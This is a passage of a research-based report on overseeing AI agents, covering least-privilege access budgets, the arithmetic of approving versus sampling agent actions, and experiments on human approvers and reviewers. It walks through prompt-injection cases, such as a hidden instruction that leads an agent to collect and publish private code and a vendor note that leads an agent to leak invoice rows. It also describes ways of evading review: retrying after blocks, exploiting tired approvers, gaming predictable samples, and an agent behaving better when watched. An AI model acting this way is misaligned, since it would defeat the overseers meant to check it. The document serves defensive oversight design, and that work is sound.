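The main objection to narrow access is practical. Agents are valuable because they can handle work that nobody planned for, and narrow access prevents this. If the agent asks for more access each time, the user has to supervise it constantly and will probably grant broad access to stop the requests. People have struggled with least privilege for decades, even without agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one security company's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed.

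The main example is GitHub, where programmers store and share code. With one common type of access token, an agent can use about 40 tools in every repository its user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. Summarising the open issues in one repository requires only two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would be safer, but later tasks might require changing code or using a different repository, which the token would not allow.

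One proposal, elastic least privilege, starts the agent with a small baseline of access. The agent can borrow more by itself, within an outer limit its owner has set, and loses the extra access automatically when the loan expires. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time, and the agent can see how much of the budget each choice would use. Requests that the budget can't cover go to the owner.

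The price of access depends on how powerful it is and how many of three properties the session already has: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to send information out or change something. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The three properties are dangerous in combination, so the proposal forbids any session from having all of them. The price of everything a session has borrowed is multiplied by 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the three properties already present. The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. Repeated requests raise the price further.

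Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a budget of 600 units that refills by five a minute. An agent that has to fix a program in a public repository has already read public comments, which count as untrusted text, so reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access to a public repository brings in a second property, and the combined rate for both rises to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes, borrows write access for six more and then returns everything, it uses 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would use 240.

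In a second example, the agent receives a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to one private repository after another. Each one counts more against its limit than the last, and after eight it can't borrow a ninth. The owner then gets one request covering 22 repositories instead of 22 separate prompts. A request that broad should look odd during a job that only involved summarising comments. When the agent tries to publish, the system blocks it because publishing would complete the forbidden combination. The system blocks it again after the borrowed access has expired, since the private code is still in the agent's memory.

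GitHub can already issue tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories, but the full system is still a proposal. Its examples come from a short simulation with numbers chosen to show how it behaves. In the simulated attack, the ban on the dangerous combination prevented the theft. The budget only limited how much private code the agent held and for how long, which is modest protection when a leak takes seconds. The ban also blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner makes an exception. The whole system fails if the agent can reach a forgotten password outside it.

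It is still unclear whether agents would use their budgets sensibly. The experiment with labelled tools, which shares three authors with this proposal, tested a simple version of visible costs without a budget. The labels mostly changed the order in which models tried their tools. An enforced budget would at least limit an agent that ignores the costs, but if the budget were too small, the owner would still get the frequent requests that the proposal is meant to reduce.

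## What checking every action or only a sample can catch: the arithmetic

The refund agent can still pay bad claims within its limits. A company can look for them by reviewing every action before it runs or by checking a sample afterwards. A simple model roughly estimates what each method catches and how many hours it takes. The inputs are illustrative round numbers, because real catch rates vary a lot with the task and the reviewer.

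### A model of the two kinds of review

Suppose an agent proposes *N* actions, and a share *p* of them are harmful. A person must approve each action and catches a share *r* of the harmful ones. The number of harmful actions that get through is *N* × *p* × (1 − *r*). If one in 1,000 of 10,000 actions is harmful and the reviewer catches 80% of those, two of the 10 harmful actions get through. If the reviewer also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, that blocks about 100 of them.

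Sampled review can reveal a fault that would otherwise continue, though it can't prevent the bad refund the reviewer picks. If the reviewer checks a share *s* of all actions and recognises the fault in a share *d* of the faulty ones checked, the chance of noticing any one occurrence is *s* × *d*. The chance of noticing at least one of *k* occurrences is 1 − (1 − *s* × *d*)ᵏ, and it takes 1/(*s* × *d*) occurrences on average to notice the fault.

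With a 5% sample and 60% detection, *s* × *d* is 3%. The reviewer therefore has a 3% chance of noticing a fault that happens once, and about a 78% chance if it happens 50 times. The first detection comes after about 33 occurrences on average, but in about one case in 20 the fault will occur nearly 100 times before anyone notices it.

Sampling is more useful for agents than it might appear from these numbers, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that relies on a vendor's page the agent's owner would have rejected, and places 40 orders before anyone looks. A clerk who misread the page would probably have placed one order. The 5% sample would have had a 70% chance of catching at least one of the agent's 40 orders.

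Approving all 10,000 actions at 15 seconds each takes about 42 hours, roughly a working week, while checking a 5% sample at two minutes each takes about 17 hours. If the company used all 42 hours for two-minute checks, it could check 12.5% of the actions and would first notice a repeated fault after about 13 occurrences instead of 33. But it would still have only a 7.5% chance of noticing a single harmful email.

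The formula also leaves out the delay before review. At $100 each, 33 bad refunds cost $3,300, but if the reviewer reads the sample only on Fridays, a fault that starts on Monday can continue all week, and only the daily cap limits the losses.

### What a clean sample proves

If a reviewer checks *n* actions and finds no faults, the reviewer can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the true fault rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because the chance of *n* clean checks at a true rate of *q* is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. Drug-safety regulators rely on the same rule for side effects not seen in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (2024).

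So 500 clean checks put the rate of harmful actions below about 0.6%, which still allows for about 60 in 10,000. Sampling can find common faults quickly, but ruling out rare ones takes much longer. Getting the limit down to 0.1% would require 3,000 clean checks, or 100 hours at two minutes each, which is more than twice as long as approving all 10,000 actions at 15 seconds each.

This also assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer recognises only a fraction *d* of faults, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). At 60% detection, the same 500 clean checks allow for a rate of 1%, or 100 harmful actions. Medicine has a similar problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) notes that studies find substantially more side effects when they actively look for them or use checklists. If the reviewer can't recognise a type of fault, *d* is zero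 for that type, and no number of clean checks provides a limit. This could easily happen if the reviewer sees only the agent's finished reply and not the tool calls behind it.

The limit is also a poor estimate of the actual rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautiously using such upper limits in later cost calculations can backfire. A shop that budgets for 60 bad refunds because it found none in 500 checks will probably overspend on review.

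The number of checks needed to find a fault depends on how common the fault is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calculates this number for a proposed audit in which staff at AI companies explain work that AI did for them. If 25% of projects would fail the audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, a 99% chance takes 90 audits and a 90% chance takes 45. These numbers assume that an audit never misses a failure. If each audit has only a 60% chance of detecting a failure, a 90% chance of finding at least one takes 76 audits instead of 45.

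### Checking risky actions more often

A reviewer with time for 500 checks can use most of them on actions that look risky. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 actions look risky, for example because the refund is close to the limit or the customer's account is new. The reviewer could check 400 of these and 100 of the other 9,000. The table compares this with an even 5% sample, again with 60% detection.

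| Sample and location of the fault | Chance of noticing it if it happens once | Chance if it happens 50 times | Average occurrences up to the first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even sample, fault anywhere | 3% | 78% | 33 |
| Weighted sample, fault only in risky actions | 24% | Over 99% | 4 |
| Weighted sample, 80% of occurrences in risky actions | 19% | Over 99% | 5 |
| Weighted sample, fault only in the other actions | 0.7% | 28% | 150 |

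For the same 17 hours of work, the weighted sample finds most faults much sooner, provided the company has guessed correctly where they are. If the risky group contained only 10% of the faults, in proportion to its size, the reviewer would on average find as many as with an even sample. The main danger is that a fault occurring only in actions nobody considered risky can continue for far longer than it would with an even sample.

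Clean results from the lightly checked group don't mean much either. By the rule of three, 100 clean checks show only that the group's rate of harmful actions is below about 3%, which allows for 270 among the 9,000, and more if detection is imperfect. Bodkin and colleagues recommend choosing some audits at random so that trends remain meaningful, and using warning signs to find rarer failures early. To get an overall error rate from a weighted sample, a shop also has to calculate each group's rate separately and weight it by the group's size. Otherwise the risky group will make the agent look worse than it is.

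### Which actions need approval first

Factories face a similar choice when they inspect incoming parts. In 1986 the statistician W. Edwards Deming argued that they should usually inspect either every part or none. Michel Baudin explains on his blog (2017) that the choice depends on the share of defective parts. Inspecting every part saves money if that share is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one.

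SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists the assumptions behind the rule, including that the factory will test the final product anyway. Nobody routinely tests whether a customer deserved a refund, and a person approving agent actions will miss some bad ones. Given these differences, approval is worthwhile when *p* × *r* × the harm from one bad action is greater than the cost of a check.

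At $40 an hour, a 15-second check costs about 17 cents. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer catches 80% of those, approval is worthwhile when a harmful action would cost more than about $210, so it isn't worthwhile for a $100 refund. If emailing the customer file to an outsider would cost the shop $1 million, approval is worthwhile even if only one such email in nearly five million is harmful. False blocks and waiting time raise these thresholds, but hardly enough to change the decision for the customer file.

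This comparison depends on *p*, which the shop doesn't know in advance and which can change. If the agent misreads a new returns policy and more than about 0.2% of $100 refunds are bad, checking every one becomes worthwhile. The shop would find this out by sampling, so it needs to sample even low-value actions that aren't worth approving one by one.

Darapaneni and colleagues account for errors that spread from one unreviewed action to the next, so in their formula each unreviewed action costs the company more as the share of unreviewed actions grows. Reviewing only some actions can then be best, whereas without this effect the best choice is to review all or none, as in Deming's rule. In their example, if the expected harm from an action is about 30% of the cost of reviewing it, the company should leave 78% of actions unreviewed. If the harm is 80% of the review cost, that share falls to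 8%. They acknowledge that nobody has measured these quantities for real agents, so the percentages only illustrate the trade-off. They also conclude that a company should set a different level of review for each class of action, which is more practical than using one percentage for everything.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, classify actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Standing rules then block some actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. For the refund desk, the sorting might look like this:

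| Action | Can the shop undo the harm? | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $100 | Often, and it can absorb the loss if not | Allow, then sample |
| Reply to a customer about their own order | Usually, by sending a correction | Allow, then sample |
| Change prices across the whole shop | Only partly, because customers may already have ordered | Approve first |
| Pay a new supplier a large sum | Often not | Approve first |
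| Email customer records to an outsider | No | Block, or approve first if the job requires it |

The shop's ability to repair the harm is what matters, and this may differ from its ability to reverse the action. The shop can't unsend a reply to a customer, but a second email will fix most mistakes in it. It can reverse a price change in seconds, but by then it may owe hundreds of customers goods at the wrong price.

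Sorting also saves time. If 200 of the 10,000 actions require approval, a reviewer can spend two minutes on each and finish in under seven hours. Reviewing a 5% sample of the rest at the same pace takes another 16. The total is about 23 hours, a little over half the time needed to look at every action for 15 seconds, and the dangerous actions get eight times as much attention. But the sorting has to be accurate. If the rules wrongly allow 5% of the harmful actions through without review, a reviewer who catches 80% of the rest catches only 76% overall.

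### Errors that come in groups

The detection formula treats each check as a separate chance to notice the fault, but in practice a reviewer who doesn't know the returns policy will miss the same mistake every time. Suppose 60% detection means that the reviewer always recognises 60% of fault types and never recognises the other 40%. The chance of noticing a fault that happens 50 times then falls from 78% to 55%, and can't rise above 60% however often the fault recurs. A second reviewer with different knowledge would help more than a larger sample.

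Grouping also weakens the rule of three. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed attacks from a public contest in which people tried to make a payment agent in a simulated bank send money to forbidden recipients. With no check on the payments, the agent paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. With a fixed check on each payment, it did so in none of 69,297 runs. Uchibeke's company makes the check.

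If all of those clean runs were independent, the true failure rate would be below 0.0043%. But they came from only 790 contest sessions, replayed many times on 14 models. Uchibeke therefore uses an upper limit of 3/790, or 0.38%, almost 90 times as high. This caution is reasonable because a single session produced 67 of the 140 bad payments in the unchecked runs.

Researchers who study disease in farm animals have the same problem, because animals in one herd tend to resemble each other. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (2021) gives a correction called the design effect, 1 + (*b* − 1) × *ρ*, where *b* is the number of checks per group and *ρ* measures how alike the members of a group are. If a reviewer takes 500 checks from 25 conversations, 20 from each, and *ρ* is 0.3, the design effect is 6.7. Those checks provide about as much information as 75 independent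 ones, so the rule of three gives a limit of roughly 4%, instead of the 0.6% it would give for 500 independent checks. Checking one action from each of 500 conversations avoids most of the problem.

### Reviewers who get tired

Someone who approves 10,000 actions in a row is unlikely to maintain a constant catch rate. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. Turan applied the model to 125 actions by programming agents, 83 of which should have gone to a person.

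With a capacity of 50 reviews, the best policy sent 72% of the actions to the reviewer and let 22% of the dangerous ones through. Sending everything let 39% through, so the extra reviews made the system less safe. But this result follows directly from the assumed decline, and Turan didn't test any people. The decline is also very steep. At 15 seconds a review, this reviewer would reach the 20% floor in under 25 minutes, and the model doesn't include breaks. At that floor, eight of the 10 harmful actions in the original example would get through instead of two.

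Attackers can also exploit tired reviewers. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind many routine ones, and a reviewer with a capacity of 25. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for approval, 50 routine actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When the system sent only 26%, the reviewer caught the malicious action until there were about 100 routine ones.

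*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends measuring reviewers' attention by planting known errors among the real requests and recording how many they catch. A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 24 out of 30, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to just over 90%. The paper also recommends a limit on each reviewer's workload, beyond which the system slows down, pauses less important agents or adds reviewers.

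### Harm that becomes permanent

Sampling suits reversible actions only if someone notices a mistake while it can still be reversed. If an agent makes a particular mistake once a day, the 5% sample will take 20 days on average to find it. By then a customer may have spent a mistaken refund, or other systems may have copied a wrong address. To catch such mistakes in time, the company has to check a larger share of actions or keep the means to reverse them for longer. An agent should need approval to delete backups, because deleting them can make its other mistakes permanent.

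### Agents that react to being checked

The approval formula doesn't account for an agent trying again after a block. If a reviewer catches 80% of harmful requests and judges each one independently, an agent that keeps trying has a 49% chance of getting one through within three attempts. *agent-risk* (2026) tested approval gates that let the agent continue after a refusal. Its rule accepted a gate only if harm was confidently no higher than 25% and task success no lower than 37%. One gate would have been accepted if every block had counted as harm prevented, but it failed the rule when agents actually ran with the gate in place.

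A fixed rule doesn't wear down in this way. In one part of Uchibeke's test, the policy allowed no payments. Models tried to pay in 4,960 runs, often trying again after a refusal, and the check refused all 9,385 attempts.

Sampling is also easier to evade if the sample is predictable. A dishonest customer who learns that the shop rarely checks refunds under $50 can claim $49. In the weighted sample above, moving a false claim from the risky group to the other one reduces the chance of detection from 24% to 0.7%. An agent could cause the same problem by behaving more carefully whenever it could tell that someone would check its work. In Bodkin and colleagues' procedure, auditors prepare without notifying the people responsible for the work, then give them too little notice of the meeting to learn what they should already have known. The equivalent for an agent is to choose the sample after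 the agent has finished acting, using a program it can't read.

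## Experiments on people who approve agent actions

The calculations above assumed that a reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions, but people may catch far fewer. In three experiments from the second half of 2026, people stopped between 14% and 76% of the actions they should have refused. The rate depended on what the screen showed, how the researchers set up the task and what they counted as harmful.

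### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor recruited them for a coding study, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

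The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's reviewer model, which blocked 937, or 89%. The model blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused.

| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

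A person and the model together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 800 more commands than a person alone would have stopped, but only 0.6 percentage points more than the model alone. To add those 0.6 points, the person would have to review every action the model allowed.

If people and the model made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the model missed, but they refused only six. Those commands were apparently harder for people to catch too, so the testers didn't add much of an independent check.

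However, the testers saw every prompt and were the only check in their sessions. If a model screened requests first and passed on only the doubtful ones, reviewers might examine those much more carefully because there were few of them, or might hardly look because they knew the model had already screened everything. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to support a change to it, so the missing details matter. It doesn't report a false-block rate for either the testers or the model, or the number of different commands. If the testers saw the same few commands repeatedly, the model's 89% is based on far fewer than 1,053 separate tests. The testers' background is also unclear, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduced on a blog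 about AI and programming. Willison accepts that constant approval prompts don't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

Despite these doubts, a catch rate this low changes the earlier arithmetic. If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful and a person catches 13.6% of those, between eight and nine get through, compared with two at an 80% catch rate. At 17 cents a check, approval is then worthwhile only when a harmful action would cost more than about $1,200, up from $210. Checking an email that contains the whole customer file would still be worth 17 cents, but the person would probably miss it.

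### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's refusal rate stayed flat. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have identified it as a core vulnerability, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it deliberately.

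Some of the fall from 17% to 5% may come from differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who click through prompts fastest are the most likely to reach 50. Anthropic doesn't say whether it allowed for this.

People respond less to a security warning each time they see it, a problem called habituation that is much older than AI agents. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) studied it with brain scans in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*. In one experiment in the review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, attention to a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to two within three exposures. If agents' prompts have the same effect, people lose most of their attention long before the 50th prompt, which would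 fit the testers' low rate even early in a session.

But people don't ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million real browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about insecure connections, while Firefox users clicked through only a third of those and a tenth of warnings about malicious sites. The difference between the two browsers suggests that design matters a great deal. Agents' prompts are harder to take seriously than browser warnings because nearly all of them concern harmless commands, and Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they see.

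### Rules that people set in advance

Standing rules might reduce fatigue because they mean fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August on 113 people in the United States who don't work in software. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assistant's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

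People in one group allowed or denied all 18 actions themselves. For another group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other 10 to the participant. People in the rules group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

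| | Per-action approval | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The 53.9% for model review depends on people's decisions as well as the model's, so it doesn't measure what a model can catch on its own. Yan's model could only allow an action or pass it to a person. It passed on all seven overreach actions, and people approved nearly half of them. Blocking everything it passed on would have stopped all of the overreach, but also three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

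The standing rules gave little protection because most of them deferred the decision. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. The "never" rules blocked 31 actions, and the "allow" rules let 15 through. Even if participants had denied those 15 actions, the group would have blocked only 46% of overreach.

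A "never" rule would have worked well for private information, because both actions of that kind were overreach and blocking them would not have stopped any necessary work. But only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know what the assistant would try to do that day, and in the other categories "never" rules also blocked necessary actions, 11 in total. A ban on spending, for example, would have blocked both the lounge pass and the airport ride.

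None of this explains why people with rules did worse than people without them, and their answers to questions before the task don't either. When Yan adjusted for those answers, people in the rules group were still about 20 points more likely to approve an overreach prompt than people in the model-review group. In 24 of 56 cases, they approved something they had earlier said the assistant should never do. They may have assumed that any action reaching them had already passed a check, but Yan didn't collect their reasons.

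The groups may also have differed from the start. Yan assigned people at random, but exclusions left 16 in the rules group, 34 in per-action approval and 44 in model review. The other 19 people in the rules group were recruited later for that group alone. Without them the result is similar, with rules blocking 25 points less overreach than per-action approval. Still, if each group had been equally likely, chance would rarely produce a split as uneven as 16, 34 and 44. More people may have quit when they had to set rules, and those who stayed could have been unusual. The comparison with model review is even weaker, because it wasn't statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

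Yan counts any action outside the assigned tasks as overreach, even if the participant was happy with it. Under per-action approval, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would consider helpful. Excluding that action raises the share of overreach this group blocked from 59.6% to 68%.

People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a user's confidence is poor evidence that a permission system works. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time over 18 actions. They might save time over several weeks, since people only have to set them once.

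### When each step is allowed but the result isn't

An approver can read a prompt carefully and still miss the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. The agent then requests approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent has permission to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the email would give the auditor the data the user wanted to withhold.

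This is a cumulative violation, in which each step is acceptable by itself but the combination breaks the user's instructions. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request. To catch a cumulative one, the approver has to know what happened earlier, including where the file came from.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers from social media, with 20 people per screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. The simplest screen had a short description of the action. Another added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The log screen also included the user's original instructions and every earlier step in time order. The researchers' own design, a "ledger", contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant steps and summarised their combined effect. In the invoice example, it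 showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The ledger didn't mark this as a violation, so the approver still had to decide.

| Screen | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
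| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

The ledger reduced unsafe approvals by more than half compared with the short description, but it doubled the median time. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, since the log, which has all the facts, accounts for 22.5 of the 31 points.

The gain from organising those facts is uncertain. People approved 29 of 120 malicious requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate an improvement of 7.9 points, but the plausible range is from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The ledger saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log. It didn't help with violations that depended on several intermediate steps, where people approved seven of 30 malicious requests with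 either screen. The ledger's single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of events.

People also denied more harmless requests with the ledger (14.2%) than with the short description (8.3%). If the rates in the study applied to 10,000 real actions, 10 of them harmful, the ledger would stop about three more harmful actions and wrongly block nearly 600 more harmless ones. In practice, people who rarely see a malicious request would presumably deny far fewer harmless ones but probably miss more of the malicious ones. The study was exploratory, and the researchers don't state whether they assigned people to the screens at random.

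The volunteers received accurate summaries, but in real use, software has to work out what went into each file, and approvers will depend on it being right. Hossain and colleagues separately tested a monitor that does this. It detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it had too little evidence to judge the other six. When records of earlier steps were incomplete, its detection rate for cumulative violations fell from 86% to 64%. A confident but wrong summary might mislead people more than a plain log would, but the researchers haven't tested that yet.

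The monitor can also work without a person. The researchers ran two agents based on small models and let the monitor block any action it classified as a violation or couldn't assess. The agents carried out unauthorised actions in 13 of 240 malicious runs, down from 110 without the monitor, and completed eight fewer of 240 harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software decide the clear cases and sending people those with missing evidence. That seems sensible because people do poorly when they have to approve every action.

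### What an approval screen should show

Hossain and colleagues based the ledger on four principles that would suit most approval screens. First, the screen repeats the user's original restriction word for word, so the approver doesn't have to remember it. Second, it shows the exact tool, file and recipient from the system's own records, because a compromised agent could describe its action misleadingly. If any of these details change after approval, the system checks again. Third, the screen states the combined effect of the action and the steps that led to it. Fourth, it links each claim to evidence and shows where evidence is missing.

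Suppose the refund agent requests approval to email a supplier about a lost parcel. A poor prompt would read "Send email with attachment to supplier?" A better one would show the clerk that the job was to ask about one parcel, that the attachment contains 4,200 customer addresses, and that the shop has never sent this supplier a file before. The clerk could then judge the request in a few seconds without opening anything.

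Prompts in programming tools often lack this kind of information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show commands instead of the effects on the user's files. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, describes a browser game in which players allowed or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. In more than 40,000 games, players missed only 11.7% of blatantly destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. But they approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time. This command runs a script stored in the project, which in the game sent data to an outside server. The script's text was in the history just above the prompt, so most players either didn't read it or didn't recognise the danger. A warning about the outside server might have worked better if it had been in the prompt itself.

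Interrupting people helps them notice that an agent has been compromised, but many still miss it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with help from an agent they had secretly compromised. After a single warning at the start, 8.6% of people noticed anything odd, compared with 20.0% of those who had a constant reminder and 25.0% of those who got an alert that stopped their work and required a response. The study measured whether people noticed a problem, not whether they approved an action. The reported group sizes are also inconsistent, so the percentages are rough.

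Yan recommends that the screen where people set standing rules show examples of the actions "ask" will bring back to them, because "ask" can look like a cautious compromise but blocks nothing by itself. Another suggestion is to offer a narrower rule after repeated approvals, such as always allowing messages to a particular person. This could avoid many prompts, but Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If someone has been approving out of fatigue, the new rule would make those careless decisions permanent. For actions that can be reversed, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

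### Why the catch rates differ so much

The table compares the results for people who judged requests themselves, without standing rules or a model's help.

| Study | Harmful share of prompts | Prompts per person | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | Varied, over 50 in some sessions | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 12 | 45.0% |
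| Yan, per-action approval | 39% | 18 | 59.6% |
| Wauters | About 34% | About 10 per game | About 66% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 50% | 12 | 75.8% |

The share of harmful prompts is probably the most important difference. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, in some cases after dozens of ordinary ones, while at least a third of the prompts in the other studies were harmful. People who regularly find harmful requests have good reason to keep checking. But none of these studies varied only this share, an experiment that Hossain and colleagues recommend.

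Fatigue during a session does not fully explain the gap, because even early in a session Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands, far below the rate in any other study.

The testers were also there to write software, and each prompt interrupted them. Yan's participants had no other job and were told to make decisions as if they were supervising a new assistant. One participant in Li and colleagues' study missed the problem because they were "more focused on solving problems".

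Plain wording probably helped Yan's participants too, because people don't need expertise to judge a request to "read your private messages", as they would for a shell command. The effect of wording on Anthropic's result is harder to assess, because the company calls its commands clearly dangerous but doesn't list them.

Nobody in these experiments was protecting their own data, so testers lost nothing by approving a destructive command and may reasonably not have cared. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) studied this effect with 67 bank customers in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*. Some logged in to their own accounts, while others played a customer with a test account. The role players behaved significantly less securely, which suggests that programmers working on their own code would refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. The improvement might be modest, though, because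 23 of 25 people using their own accounts still entered their passwords after the researchers removed the picture that the bank used to show its site was genuine.

Anthropic's 13.6% is probably the most realistic of these rates for routine prompts during programming, because truly dangerous commands are rare there too. It may be somewhat low. The higher rates are more plausible for a clerk who decides on a few serious requests a day, written in plain language and shown with the evidence on the same screen. Even under those conditions, people using the ledger approved almost a quarter of the malicious requests.

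## Experiments on people who check finished work

Sampled review relies on a person noticing faults in work an agent has already finished. The reviewer usually has more time than someone facing an approval prompt, and can see the result as well as the request. In recent experiments, people still missed many faults, often while confident that the work was fine.

### Faults that pass the tests

The most detailed of these experiments is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Its 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote code straight into the file, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. They had to run a set of tests and could submit their work only once these passed. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic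 functions.

Each person got two tasks in which the agent's first version was correct, two in which it had a silent fault and two in which it had a visible one. Code with a silent fault breaks a requirement but still passes the tests. A visible fault makes the tests fail, and in this experiment a comment beside the failed test explained the problem.

Participants readily found the visible faults, which is unsurprising because they couldn't finish without a passing result. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults (39%).

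That average combines very different results for different faults. In a scheduling task, the agent's code merged two classes if one began when the other ended, and only one person in 12 fixed this. In a billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of 12 people fixed it. Average confidence was high in both tasks, at 4.1 out of 5 for scheduling and 4.5 for billing.

Programming skill seemed to help people fix the silent faults. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

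### Feeling careful, acting carefully and finding the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people often treat as one. Perceived oversight is how confident and thorough reviewers say they were. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check the work. Effective oversight is whether they found the fault and fixed it.

Confidence was almost useless for predicting the other two measures. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed a silent fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers showed them their results after the first three tasks, but average confidence on tasks with silent faults barely changed afterwards.

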